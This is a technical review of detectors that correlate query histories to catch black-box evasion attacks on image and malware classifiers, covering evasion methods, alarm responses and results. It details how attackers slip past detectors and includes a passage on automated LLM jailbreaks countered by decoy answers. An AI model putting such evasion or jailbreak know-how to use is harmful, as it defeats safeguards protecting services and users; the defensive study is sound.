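The look-alike traffic shows that a single close match is weak evidence. Three newer methods examine how a series of requests develops. One of them, Park and colleagues' GWAD, uses the angles between successive changes. It sorts the cosines of the last 256 angles into a 201-bin histogram, which a neural network classifies as benign traffic or one of six kinds of attack.

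Three unrelated photographs give an average cosine of about −0.5, by the same algebra that gives −0.5 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In the CIFAR-10 measurements, the benign mean was −0.494 and the standard deviation about 0.39. An attack can be distinguished because its cosines cluster around a few values. For benign training data, the researchers used artificial cosines drawn from four normal distributions with means of 0 or −0.5 instead of real traffic.

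In tests with 100,000 requests from each attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier, GWAD detected 99.98% of the Boundary Attack's requests, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA. It also detected every request from QEBA and SurFree, two attacks it was not trained on. Its false alarm rate was 0% on shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures, 0.03% on ImageNet, 0% on the street scenes and 1.29% on the aerial pictures. The rate rose to 17.99% on successive film frames, which is lower than the other two detectors' rates but far too high for a service that receives video.

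A fixed camera could be even harder for GWAD. If nothing moves, each image is the same scene plus new sensor noise, which is the same form that an attack's search queries take. The cosines should then cluster around −0.5, as they do for HopSkipJumpAttack. Compression and changing light would make this pattern less clear, and the paper doesn't test a fixed camera. A company whose customers use fixed cameras could add their traffic to the training data, but the network would then have to distinguish two nearly identical histograms.

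The method holds up well when an attacker changes the spacing of the requests. OARS, the adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues, uses a detector's refusals to learn how far apart its requests must be. Park and colleagues combined it with four existing attacks:

| Attack combined with OARS | Success against Blacklight | Against PIHA | Against GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 75% | 71% | 0% |
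| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| Square | 96% | 100% | 5% |

This is partly because OARS targets distances, which GWAD ignores. The researchers also let attackers vary the noise in their trial pictures. GWAD still detected all of the attacks with variation up to 0.24 on the paper's scale. At 0.30, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded 62% of the time and NES 10%, so an attacker willing to fail more often may sometimes evade GWAD.

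Innocent requests between the attack requests reduce detection more. GWAD detected every attack with up to 1.5 innocent requests per attack request, 80% with two, and almost none with ten. Other customers' requests have the same effect, and the first illustration had about 10,400 of them for each attack request.

GWAD+ addresses this by adding a preliminary filter. The filter shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and keeps only the outlines, in black and white. It then counts the pixels that differ between the new picture and each of the last 100, and divides by the total number of outline pixels in the two. The result is 0 if the outlines are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Only pictures with a low enough value go on to the angle test. With ten innocent requests per attack request, GWAD+ had a detection rate above 99.2% on four attacks.

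The innocent requests in that test were ordinary, dissimilar pictures. Film frames would pass the filter just as attack requests do, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for GWAD+ on such traffic. The filter's memory is also too short to catch slow attacks. The service with 10 million requests a day receives about 6,900 every minute, so an attacker who sends one request a minute never has two among the last 100. The researchers tried memories of up to 1,000 requests, which would still be too short. A separate memory for each account would help against an attacker who uses only one account.

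GWAD may not need the full 256 values. With only 16, it detected all requests from HopSkipJumpAttack and 99.4% of those from another attack. A shorter window would allow an earlier alarm, but the paper doesn't report how it affects false alarms. With 16 values, a histogram of legitimate traffic could look concentrated by chance.

### Linking requests into a graph

*Query Provenance Analysis* describes a detector, QPA, that connects related requests and judges each connected group as a whole:

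1. It describes the new picture with PIHA's hash (or, for the grey MNIST digits, Blacklight's) and finds the most similar earlier request. Similarity is the share of hash values that the two have in common.
2. If the similarity is high enough, it links the two requests and records the similarity as the weight of the link. The cut-off comes from benign traffic. The service loads about 1,000 honest pictures at the start and takes the 90th percentile of the similarities among them.
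3. It adds up the weights in each group.
4. It looks for groups with unusually high sums, using Grubbs's test for outliers. The test takes the largest sum, subtracts the mean of all the sums, and divides by their standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value, the group is suspicious, and the test runs again on the rest.
5. A neural network for graphs examines the suspicious groups with more than 15 requests. It has learned to recognise the shape of a search, in which a cluster of trials surrounds one picture and the next cluster begins a step away.

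The sum in the third step addresses the main weakness of a single threshold. If an attacker keeps every request at a similarity of 0.3 to its nearest earlier request, the sum after 200 requests is 199 × 0.3 ≈ 60. An honest customer who uploads one file twice produces a similarity of 1, but the sum is also only 1. Lowering each similarity therefore does little to help the attacker if the search still takes many requests.

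The paper tests six attacks on four image collections, with attack requests making up 1% of the traffic. QPA's mean detection coverage, the share of an attack's requests that the detector flags, was 96%, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. Most of the difference came from two attacks. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 3% of the Boundary Attack's requests and 5% of SurFree's, while QPA flagged 99% of both. Blacklight can still detect an attack when its coverage is low, since its first flag came after about nine requests on average. QPA's came after about 20 across all the tests, because it has to wait for a group to form.

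QPA's mean false alarm rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.77% for Blacklight and 0.17% for PIHA. One run on the handwritten digits, with a rate of 13%, raised Blacklight's average, and the mean of its other 23 runs was about 0.07%. On CIFAR-10, QPA had more false alarms than Blacklight in four of the six tests and lower coverage of HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA.

The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how much of the traffic comes from attacks. The paper reports that 98% of QPA's flags were correct in a test where one request in a hundred came from an attack. In the first illustration, a 0.04% false alarm rate gives 4,000 false flags a day. At 96% coverage, the attack would add about 920 correct flags, so only about 19% of all flags would be correct.

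QPA's clearest advantage is on video. It flagged 0.23% of the frames from the 100 face videos. At that rate, a camera sending one still per second would have about 200 frames flagged a day, compared with 27,000 under Blacklight. According to the paper, people in real videos move and turn, so their frames form several loose clusters, whereas attack requests form one dense cluster. A camera aimed at an empty corridor would lack this variation, and the sum of its links would grow all day. Avoiding false alarms would then depend entirely on the graph network in the last step. In a separate test, removing that network raised the average false alarm rate from about zero to 5.3%, while removing the cut-off for links instead raised it to 1.3%.

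Attacks using OARS succeeded in 4% of cases against QPA on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. QPA did worst against Square and QEBA on CIFAR-10, which succeeded in 20% and 18% of cases. These attacks sometimes need fewer than ten requests, so they can finish before a group is large enough to examine. Several simultaneous attacks might also hide one another, because large sums raise both the mean and the standard deviation that Grubbs's test compares against. But in a test with four simultaneous attacks on different pictures, QPA still caught 94% of the attack requests.

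The detector deletes its graphs every 24 hours, which leaves it open to the same pause-and-resume attack as Blacklight. The paper estimates that this would take 333 days, by dividing the average attack length (6,721 requests) by the roughly 20 requests QPA needs for detection. But on CIFAR-10, SurFree needs only 167 requests on average and QPA takes about 45 to detect it, so by the same reasoning that attack would take about four days. Keeping the suspicious graphs for longer would be an obvious improvement.

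### Following the classifier's scores over time

The detector by Lee and colleagues has two stages, each with its own threshold. The first groups similar requests, and the second tests their scores for correlation over time. The first threshold can be loose enough to catch nearly every attack because the second stage removes most of the legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

The first threshold was set using 10,000 requests: 2,000 camera stills, 5,000 distinct pictures and 3,000 requests from the Square attack. A search over possible settings led to thresholds of 33 matching windows out of 45 for CIFAR-10 and 7 out of 75 for ImageNet. Although Square was the only attack used for tuning, the detector later worked on four others, which is some evidence that the settings aren't specific to one method.

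The second threshold applies to the p-value from the Ljung–Box test, which is the probability of seeing correlation at least as strong as that observed if the scores were independent. The results below are for series of 15 requests.

| p-value below which the detector flags a series | Attacks detected | Honest series flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.010 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.020 | 98% | 1% |
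| 0.025 (chosen) | 100% | 2% |
| 0.050 | 100% | 5% |

The last column follows closely from the definition of a p-value. If honest scores are independent, a threshold of 0.025 flags about 2.5% of honest series by chance, or about 25 false alarms when 1,000 honest groups of stills are each tested once. A service that retests a group whenever a new request joins it has more chances to raise a false alarm, so the rate over a long camera feed could be considerably higher. The honest series behind the table also consisted of randomly chosen pictures, whereas in service the second stage receives only groups of similar ones.

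The results on look-alike traffic were better than this reasoning suggests. In the experiment with 100 sequences of each kind, the full method caught all of the attacks on both datasets and flagged none of the noisy copies or camera stills. About five false alarms would be expected by chance among the 200 look-alike sequences per dataset, unless the first stage had already cleared some of them. It would be unwise to expect zero false alarms in a larger deployment.

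A trend in the scores has the advantage that it can appear while the attacker's search is still approaching the decision boundary. An earlier detector also used the scores, but it looked for requests whose two highest scores were nearly equal, a sign that they lie close to the boundary. Lee and colleagues object that an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to success and can switch to another account or a substitute model.

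The evidence on adaptive attackers is thinner. The experiments tested OARS only against the first stage, with 20 pictures from each dataset and a limit of 50,000 requests. Neither the Boundary Attack nor HopSkipJumpAttack ever succeeded. But the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where *Query Provenance Analysis* reports success rates of 98% and 82%. The attacks in this test were evidently weaker, so their failure on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for the new method. The ImageNet result is more convincing, because there the attacks beat Blacklight in 55% and 35% of cases and still failed against the first stage. None of the experiments included an attacker who tried to disguise the trend in the scores, as one who knew about the second stage would.

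## Responding to an alarm

An alarm protects the classifier only once the service acts on it. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the usual actions are to refuse the request or ban the account. A service can also return a misleading answer, wait before acting, or send the case to a human analyst. The table compares these options and, in a separate row, the reuse of an earlier answer.

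| Response | Honest customer flagged by mistake | Attacker with many accounts | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the account at once | Loses the service | Continues from the next account | Which request raised the alarm |
| Refuse the request | Loses one answer | Gains nothing from extra accounts if the history is global | Which requests match, one by one |
| Repeat the answer to the earlier, similar request | Usually gets the right answer | As for refusal | Little, if answers are bare labels |
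| Return a misleading answer | Gets a wrong answer without knowing it | As for refusal | Little, unless they check the answer elsewhere |
| Ban the account later | Loses the service later | Gets extra answers from each account | Roughly when the alarm came |
| Send the case to an analyst | Loses little if the analyst is right | Often finishes before anyone looks | Nothing until someone acts |

### Noticing an attack without stopping it

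A detector can identify every attack and still stop very few of them. The detector by Chen and colleagues clears its history after each alarm and needs 50 new requests before it can raise another, so it can flag at most one request in 51, or about 2%. If the attacker continues from a new account, the service answers the other 98% as usual.

Li and colleagues compared this detector with Blacklight on CIFAR-10, against attackers who kept trying after being refused. The service refused every flagged request and answered the rest. Attackers could send up to 100,000 requests per attack.

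| Attack | Flagged by the 2019 detector | Attacks that succeeded anyway | Flagged by Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 1.8% | 78% | 99.6% | 0% |
| NES, query-limited version | 1.8% | 97% | 98.4% | 0% |
| NES, label-only version | 1.3% | 85% | 98.4% | 0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 82% | 68.8% | 0% |

Both detectors noticed every attack before it succeeded. On that measure alone they look equally good.

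The comparison is a little unfair to the older design, because Chen and colleagues meant the attacker to lose an account with each alarm. At 1.7% coverage, a HopSkipJumpAttack of median length (957 requests) raises about 16 alarms, and the label-only NES attack (6,447 requests) raises about 84. Refusing 16 of 957 requests clearly doesn't stop an attacker, but losing 16 accounts might, depending on their price.

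### How much longer a blocked attack takes

It is tempting to read coverage as a measure of delay. If an attack needs N answers and the detector flags a share c of its requests, the attacker has to send about

N / (1 − c)

requests to get them. The table applies this to Blacklight's coverage.

| Attack | Median requests without a defence | Predicted requests with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| ECO | 760 | 190,000 |
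| NES, query-limited version | 1,961 | 122,600 |
| NES, label-only version | 6,447 | 402,900 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 957 | 26,600 |
| Boundary Attack | 2,076 | 6,700 |

For ECO and both versions of NES, the prediction exceeds 100,000 requests, and a typical run didn't finish, as expected. The results for HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack contradict the simple reading. About half of the 100 HopSkipJumpAttack runs should have finished within 26,600 requests, and about half of the Boundary Attack runs within 6,700, but no run of either attack finished within 100,000. At the measured coverage, 100,000 requests would have brought HopSkipJumpAttack 3,600 answers, nearly four times as many as a median run needs. The Boundary Attack would have received about 31,200, or 15 times as many as its median run needs.

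Coverage may rise once the service starts refusing requests. A search that can't advance keeps sampling around the same picture, so each new trial has more stored neighbours to match. For a median HopSkipJumpAttack to take more than 100,000 requests, coverage would have to rise from 96.4% to about 99.0%, which is easy to believe. For the Boundary Attack, it would have to rise from 68.8% to 97.9%, which seems unlikely from this effect alone.

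The answers an attacker still gets may also be the least useful. HopSkipJumpAttack alternates between a binary search for the decision boundary and closely spaced samples that show which way the boundary slopes. The early steps of the search are large, so the pictures sent in those steps may match nothing in the history, while nearly all of the samples should match. An attacker who gets answers only to the large steps can find the boundary but can't tell which way to move next.

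Something similar probably happens to the Boundary Attack, which adjusts its step size according to the answers it receives. Small steps are the most likely to keep the wrong label, but also the most likely to match earlier requests. When Chen and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of each trial picture, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 2% because the distorted feedback made it misjudge the boundary and shrink its steps too far.

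The pause-and-resume test described earlier gives some support to this explanation. Attackers who waited for the next reset after each refusal could eventually get the answers they needed, and HopSkipJumpAttack took only 1,125 requests on average, not far above its usual length. Several times as many answers apparently weren't enough when they were only the ones left over after refusals. The published figures don't show how much of the effect this explanation accounts for and how much comes from rising coverage.

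Coverage, the share of an attack's requests that a detector flags, is a rough guide to protection. Flagging 69% of the Boundary Attack's requests stopped it as completely as flagging 99.6% of ECO's requests stopped ECO. A detector with higher coverage could protect less well if it missed the requests the search needs, so a company should test with refusals switched on.

These attacks also did not try to adapt. *AdvQDet* (2024), a paper on a detector that uses a fine-tuned image encoder to compare pictures, tested Blacklight against attacks that exploit refusals. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected the adapted Boundary Attack after about three requests on average, but the attack still succeeded every time.

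### Banning the account or refusing the request

Banning is the harshest response to a false alarm. Suppose that each honest request has an independent 0.1% chance of raising one, which is the rate Chen and colleagues used to set their threshold. A customer who sends 1,000 requests then has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a service may need a lower rate in practice. It could also wait for a third alarm before it bans anyone, which would reduce the customer's risk to about 8%. But each of the attacker's accounts would last about three times as long, so the strongest attack in their tests would cost 33 accounts instead of 97.

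A global history makes bans even riskier, because a match between requests from two accounts doesn't show which account belongs to the attacker, or whether either does. Someone could submit a copy of a customer's picture and get that customer banned. *AdvQDet* recommends bans only in extreme cases.

Li and colleagues chose refusal because it does not depend on finding Sybil accounts and inconveniences honest customers little. That seems right for an occasional photograph, but less so for the cameras in the previous section, since Blacklight would refuse nearly a third of their frames. Resending a refused picture doesn't help, because the match stays in the history until the next reset, up to a day later. Some classifiers can't refuse inputs at all. A spam filter has to put each email somewhere, so the company must decide in advance whether a flagged message goes to the inbox, the spam folder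 or a queue.

A refusal also reveals more than a ban. The sender learns at once whether that request matched, which is up to one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per request. Immediate bans reveal about 0.08 bits per request, going by Chen and colleagues' estimate, and the attacker loses accounts to get that information.

### Answers that mislead the attacker

*AdvQDet* proposes a less noticeable alternative, in which the service returns the stored answer to the earlier request that the new one resembles. An honest customer who uploads a photograph twice gets the correct label both times. An attacker who samples around a picture gets the same label for every matching sample and learns nothing about the slope. The attacker may not notice if the service returns only labels, but if it also returns confidence scores, two different pictures with scores identical to the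 last digit would be a strong hint that the answer was reused.

Reusing answers introduces its own errors. A still of an empty corridor may match the next still, in which someone has appeared at the far end, and the service would again report an empty corridor. Errors can also accumulate. If a sequence of pictures changes gradually from a cat into a dog, and each picture is given the previous picture's answer, the service ends up labelling a dog as a cat without running the classifier on it. To prevent this, the service should reuse only answers that the classifier computed itself, and only for pictures close to the ones it classified.

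A service can go further and falsify the answer. Li and colleagues decided against this because it takes more computation and record-keeping, and because the service must avoid giving a real attack a valid answer by mistake. Javeri and colleagues' method changes the returned scores but never the top label, so it affects only score-based attacks. With a limit of 1,000 requests and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, it reduced the success rate of the Square attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%. The attacks that still succeeded took only 11 requests on average, compared with 112 without the defence, so the method mostly stopped the longer searches. On an ImageNet classifier, two attacks designed to get around such defences succeeded in 24% and 30% of cases.

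Distorting the classifier's scores doesn't change its accuracy, but it makes the scores less reliable. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to a picture's scores added up to 0.58 on average. For example, the classifier might report 0.61 for "dog" and 0.35 for "cat" when the true scores are 0.90 and 0.06. A customer who has a person check every answer scored below 0.70 would have many more answers to check. Javeri and colleagues distort the scores for all requests, without using a detector. A service with a request history could distort the scores of flagged requests only, which would spare most customers and save computation.

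Language models can return decoys too. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies automated jailbreaks, in which an attacking program rewrites a forbidden request until the model complies. Each refusal helps the program improve the next version, so the paper's system replaces refusals with text that looks like harmful instructions but contains none. A second model writes the decoy from a short summary of the request, and a third checks whether it is convincing and sends it back for revision if not. The attacking program stops when its own judge accepts the decoy.

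On one collection of harmful requests, decoys reduced the success rate of a multi-turn attack on GPT-5-mini from 54% to 29%, and of a single-turn attack from 32% to 3%. Results varied a lot. On another collection, the success rate of the same multi-turn attack against a small 2024 model fell only from 79% to 69%. The decoys work by fooling the attack's automatic judge, so an attacker who reads them or uses a better judge could continue the attack.

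Zhao and colleagues argue that usefulness doesn't suffer, because the system acts only where the model would have refused anyway. Their argument doesn't account for customers whom the model refuses by mistake. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. If she gets a convincing false answer instead, she may believe it. Someone who receives a falsified label on a medical scan may be misled in the same way. Customers who don't know that an answer is false also have no reason to complain.

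### Delaying the ban

Chen and colleagues keep their similarity encoder secret, so a ban is one of the few events that reveal anything about it. If an account closes at the moment of the alarm, its owner knows which request was too close to the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tries to learn as much as possible from each request sends about 68 requests from each account and learns about 5.6 bits from its cancellation, as much information as 5.6 yes-or-no answers can give. At that rate, an attacker who needed 10,000 answers to imitate the encoder would use up about 1,800 accounts. Chen and colleagues also expect such an attempt to need thousands of accounts and doubt that it would work.

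The service can limit the leak further by closing accounts only after certain numbers of requests. With m possible closing points, each closure reveals at most log₂ m bits. The table assumes that no account sends more than 2²⁰ (about a million) requests. The last column is for the attack that needs 97 accounts when bans are immediate.

| When the account closes | Possible closing points | Most that a closing can reveal | Accounts needed |
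|---|---|---|---|
| At the alarm | About a million | 20 bits | 97 |
| At the next point in a series that starts at 50 and grows by 10% each time | About 104 | 6.7 bits | 88 |
| At the next power of two | 21 | 4.4 bits | About 49 |

The 20 bits in the first row are a theoretical maximum, which an attacker could approach only with hundreds of thousands of requests per account. The 5.6 bits are an estimate for an attacker who sends far fewer requests, so comparing 5.6 with 6.7 does not show that the second schedule leaks more than an immediate ban.

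Delaying an account's closure after an alarm gives the attacker extra answers. Both schedules count from the opening of the account, so older accounts get longer delays. Under the power-of-two rule, an account that raises an alarm at request 1,075 stays open until request 2,048, which leaves enough requests for a complete HopSkipJumpAttack of median length. Chen and colleagues also suggest waiting for a random number of requests after the alarm. Setting a low maximum for that number would keep the delay short regardless of the account's age. The service could also repeat stored answers during the delay, so that the attacker gains little from it.

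For a wrongly flagged customer, a delayed ban is as bad as an immediate one unless someone uses the time to check the case.

### Sending the case to an analyst

A person can often recognize things that a similarity score doesn't show, such as that 900 nearly identical pictures come from a camera above a loading bay. Lee and colleagues mention forensic investigation and reports to the authorities among the possible responses to a detection. An investigator could also compare payment details and network addresses across accounts to find Sybil accounts that have not yet raised an alarm.

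Analysts are too slow to interrupt an attack, though. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service allowed in 2019, an attack of 957 requests takes 32 seconds. Manual review is also expensive. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 false flags a day, spending two minutes on each would take 333 hours a day, or more than 40 full-time analysts. Grouping similar flags would reduce the work.

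Human review works better as a check on bans than as the only response. The service can automatically refuse flagged requests or repeat stored answers, which does limited harm if the alarm is false, and leave it to an analyst to close the account. But the analyst needs to see the pictures, and a Blacklight fingerprint doesn't show what a picture contained. The service would therefore have to keep the flagged pictures themselves, including those from innocent customers, until someone has looked at them.

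## Correlating submissions to a malware classifier

A service that scans programs for malware can keep a request history, just as an image service can. If someone submits a malicious program, gets the verdict "malicious", then changes the program and resubmits it, the log will contain a series of related files. But most of the detectors described so far look for similar requests, and similarity is harder to define for programs than for images.

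### What an attacker can change

A picture is still usable after every pixel has changed slightly, but a program may stop working after a change to a single byte. An evasion attack on a malware classifier therefore succeeds only if the changed program gets the verdict "harmless", still runs, and does the same damage. In the notation of *MalProtect*, where Rashid and Such describe their detector, the attacker looks for a program X′ with

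check(X) = check(X′), O(X) = 1 and O(X′) = 0.

Here X is the original malware, check() stands for the malicious function, and O is the verdict of the whole service, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless.

Many malware classifiers work from a list of features, each either present or absent. One feature may record whether an app asks for permission to read text messages, and another whether a program imports a certain function from the operating system. The classifier receives these features as a long row of 1s and 0s. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by 0.05, but can only switch one of these features between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance between any two different rows is therefore 1, however many features differ. Rashid and Such instead use the ℓ0 distance, the number of features that differ.

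Adding features is usually safer for the attacker than removing them. Adding an unused import or a block of harmless content doesn't change how a program behaves, but removing a function it needs breaks it. In the tests for MalProtect, attackers could add permissions to an Android app but not remove them, and could only add features to Windows programs.

Even with such rules, an attacker must still turn the changed row of features back into a working program. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, call this step the critical challenge for this kind of attack. Rashid and Such cite earlier work in which just over 60% of the examples made under similar rules ran as expected in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Evasion rates measured on features may therefore include programs that wouldn't run.

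Standard image attacks fail under these constraints. Rashid and Such tried three, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, against one malware classifier, and none succeeded once they had undone the changes that would break a program. Attacks designed for present-or-absent features do much better, succeeding within 100 requests in most cases. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 moves the classifier's score further than a faint change to a pixel does. With so few requests, a detector that needs 50 neighbours has little time to catch the attack.

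Malware also has no natural perturbation budget, so Li and colleagues' argument that attackers must send near-copies doesn't apply. Nobody looks at a program's bytes to check that it still resembles the original, so an attacker can add as much harmless content as the file format allows. Two trial versions of the same malware can therefore differ as much as two unrelated programs.

### When bytes, features and behaviour disagree

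Two programs can be close on one measure and far apart on another. The table gives typical cases.

| Pair of programs | Bytes | Static features | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program and a compressed copy that unpacks itself | Far | Often far | Same |
| Malware and a copy with 20 unused imports | Mostly close | 20 features differ | Same |
| An updater and a copy that contacts a criminal's server | Very close | Close | Different |
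| A backup tool and ransomware, which both read, encrypt and write files | Far | Can be close | Different |
| Two successive versions of a web browser | Varies | Close | Nearly the same |

A detector that compares bytes would miss the first pair, and one that compares features might miss it too. Comparing behaviour works despite added content, but the service would have to run every submission in a sandbox, which is slow, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. Similar behaviour also doesn't show that anyone is trying to evade the classifier, since successive versions of a legitimate program behave alike too.

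### How well evasion works

*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, May 2026) tested what an attacker can achieve by adding imports alone. The dataset has 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 are malware and the rest are ordinary software from five categories, such as office and security tools. Each file becomes a row of 2,713 features, one for each function that any file in the set imports. The detector combines four classifiers and caught 87.5% of the malware before the attack. A neural network then chose imports to add to each malicious file to make it look like a particular category of ordinary software. The table shows how much of the malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

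| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the chosen category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the choice of imports matters far more than their number. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for 20 well-chosen imports.

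These figures come from feature vectors and a detector built for the experiment, not a commercial product. In a much smaller check, Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to ten real malware files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. At least 12 engines still flagged each file. The check had no comparison files with random imports, so rebuilding the files with any imports may have caused some of the drop.

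The network trained against a substitute model, which was fitted to the detector's scores for about 2,660 varied training files. A service under such an attack would therefore log no series of near-copies to correlate.

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) studied 11 antivirus products and found that most static detections depended on a few short regions of the file.

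Evasion rates against research classifiers can overstate how well an attack works. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports rates of 98.35% and 92.20% for two large sets of modified Windows malware. But its classifier, a widely used benchmark called EMBER, caught only 42.1% and 73.4% of the malware in the original collections, so the evasion rates could include files that EMBER already missed before they were modified. The paper also describes an earlier attack that evaded EMBER 54% of the time but commercial products only 2.3% of the time on average.

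### How MalProtect judges a submission

MalProtect doesn't rely on closeness alone. It sits in front of the classifier and handles each submission in four steps:

1. It adds the submission's features to its shared sliding history, which holds the latest 10,000 submissions.
2. It computes six scores, which the paper calls threat indicators. A higher score means that the submission is more unusual in some respect.
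3. A decision model combines the scores and predicts whether an attack is in progress.
4. If the model predicts an attack, the service answers "malicious" without using the classifier. Otherwise the classifier gives the verdict.

Two of the indicators use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so the error measures how unusual an input is.

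To see how the scores work, suppose that honest programs have 50 features on average, and that two of them typically share 10 and differ in 80. An attacker starts with malware that has 40 features, and adds 60 harmless features in one trial and 60 different ones in the next. The two trials share 40 features and differ in 120, and both numbers are higher than for two typical unrelated honest programs. The table compares the second trial with an honest update that adds 3 features to a program with 50. It assumes that the previous trial or version is the closest match in the history. All the numbers behind the scores are invented.

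| Indicator | What it compares | Uses the history? | Attack trial | Honest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance to the nearest stored submission, with the average distance in the training data | Yes | −0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Most features shared with a stored submission, with the average in the training data | Yes | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 3A | Number of features, with the average in the training data | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
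| 3B | Number of features, with a limit set by the history | Yes | 0.05 | −0.44 |
| 4A | Autoencoder error, with the largest error in the training data | No | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4B | Autoencoder error, with a limit set by the history | Yes | 0.20 | −0.60 |

Each score is a relative difference. For indicator 2, the attack's score is (40 − 10) / 10 = 3. Indicator 1 reverses the sign because a smaller distance is more suspicious, which gives −(120 − 80) / 80 = −0.5. The limits in 3B and 4B are three standard deviations above the mean of the stored submissions. According to the paper, all scores lie between 0 and 1, but its formulas don't guarantee that, so the implementation presumably rescales or clips them.

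Indicator 2 is the most specific to malware. An attacker can make two trials less similar by adding features in bulk, but both must keep the features that do the damage. A legitimate update also shares most of its features with the previous version, however, and in the example it scores higher than the attack on both similarity indicators. Only the last four rows make the attack look more suspicious than the update.

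Another weakness of Indicator 1 is that it compares the distance to the nearest of 10,000 stored submissions with an average distance, and the nearest is usually closer than average even in honest traffic. The decision model can learn to expect this, but the score still separates attacks from honest submissions less clearly.

Rashid and Such tested two decision models. One is a logistic regression, which computes

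P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁S₁ + … + w₆S₆)),

where the S values are the six scores and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The other is a small neural network. Both learned from just over 1,000 labelled examples, which the researchers produced by simulating honest use and attacks. The two performed about equally well, so a weighted sum of the scores seems to be enough.

The response in step 4 suits malware better than pictures because every request in an evasion attack is malicious. The automatic answer is therefore correct for the attacker's submissions, and the attacker may not realise that a detector exists. However, an honest developer whose program triggers the detector gets a wrong verdict and cannot tell why.

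### Results on Android and Windows programs

The tests used two collections of Android apps, AndroZoo and DREBIN, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. Rashid and Such attacked six classifiers, each with its own defence, starting from about 230 malicious programs per collection. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had the classifier's training data but not its parameters. The first row gives the highest average success rate across classifiers, and the last gives results for the better version of MalProtect.

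| Detector in front of the classifier | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| ℓ0 distance | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues' design, adapted | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect | 13% | 5% | 6% |

MalProtect detected these attacks after about six requests on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and two on DREBIN. Attackers without the training data did slightly worse, and their success rate peaked at about 18%.

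The older detectors probably did badly for different reasons. The ℓ0 detector flags submissions that differ in fewer than 10 features, but these attackers added many features at a time. PRADA, which was designed to detect model theft, checks whether the distances between requests follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues' rule averages over 50 neighbours, so unrelated programs dominate the average until an attacker has sent dozens of requests.

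The comparison also favours MalProtect somewhat. Rashid and Such used Chen and colleagues' rule without its learned encoder, because the encoder was made for images. The rule might have done better with an encoder trained on programs. They also represented distance-based designs such as Blacklight by a simple feature count.

It is less clear how much of MalProtect's success comes from request correlation. Indicator 4A had the greatest influence on both decision models for all three collections, ahead of the similarity indicators. But 4A compares the new submission only with the training data, so it would give the same score if the history were empty. The same is true of 3A. Detection after two requests on DREBIN is consistent with a limited role for the history, since two requests provide little to correlate. The paper doesn't test 3A and 4A alone, so its results don't show how much the history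 adds.

**False alarms.** The paper shows the false alarm rates in a chart and describes MalProtect's as close to that of the classifier without a detector. PRADA raised many false alarms on nearly all the collections, and Chen and colleagues' rule did so on the Android ones. Each test used just over 1,000 submissions, of which 10% to 90% were adversarial examples. The rest were split evenly between harmless programs and ordinary malware, so a test with 10% adversarial examples had about 450 harmless programs. Even if none of these had raised an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%, or 7,000 false alarms per million harmless submissions.

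**Time and storage.** With 10,000 stored submissions, a verdict took at most 0.4 seconds on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and 0.6 seconds on DREBIN. The time grows in proportion to the number of stored submissions. At 0.4 seconds each, one machine can process about 216,000 submissions a day. The reported storage of 0.08 MB comes to 8 bytes per submission, which is too little to hold its features. Even with one bit per feature, an AndroZoo entry takes 1,250 bytes and the whole history 12.5 MB, which is still small. Eight bytes is a common size for a memory address, so the reported figure may include only pointers to the entries.

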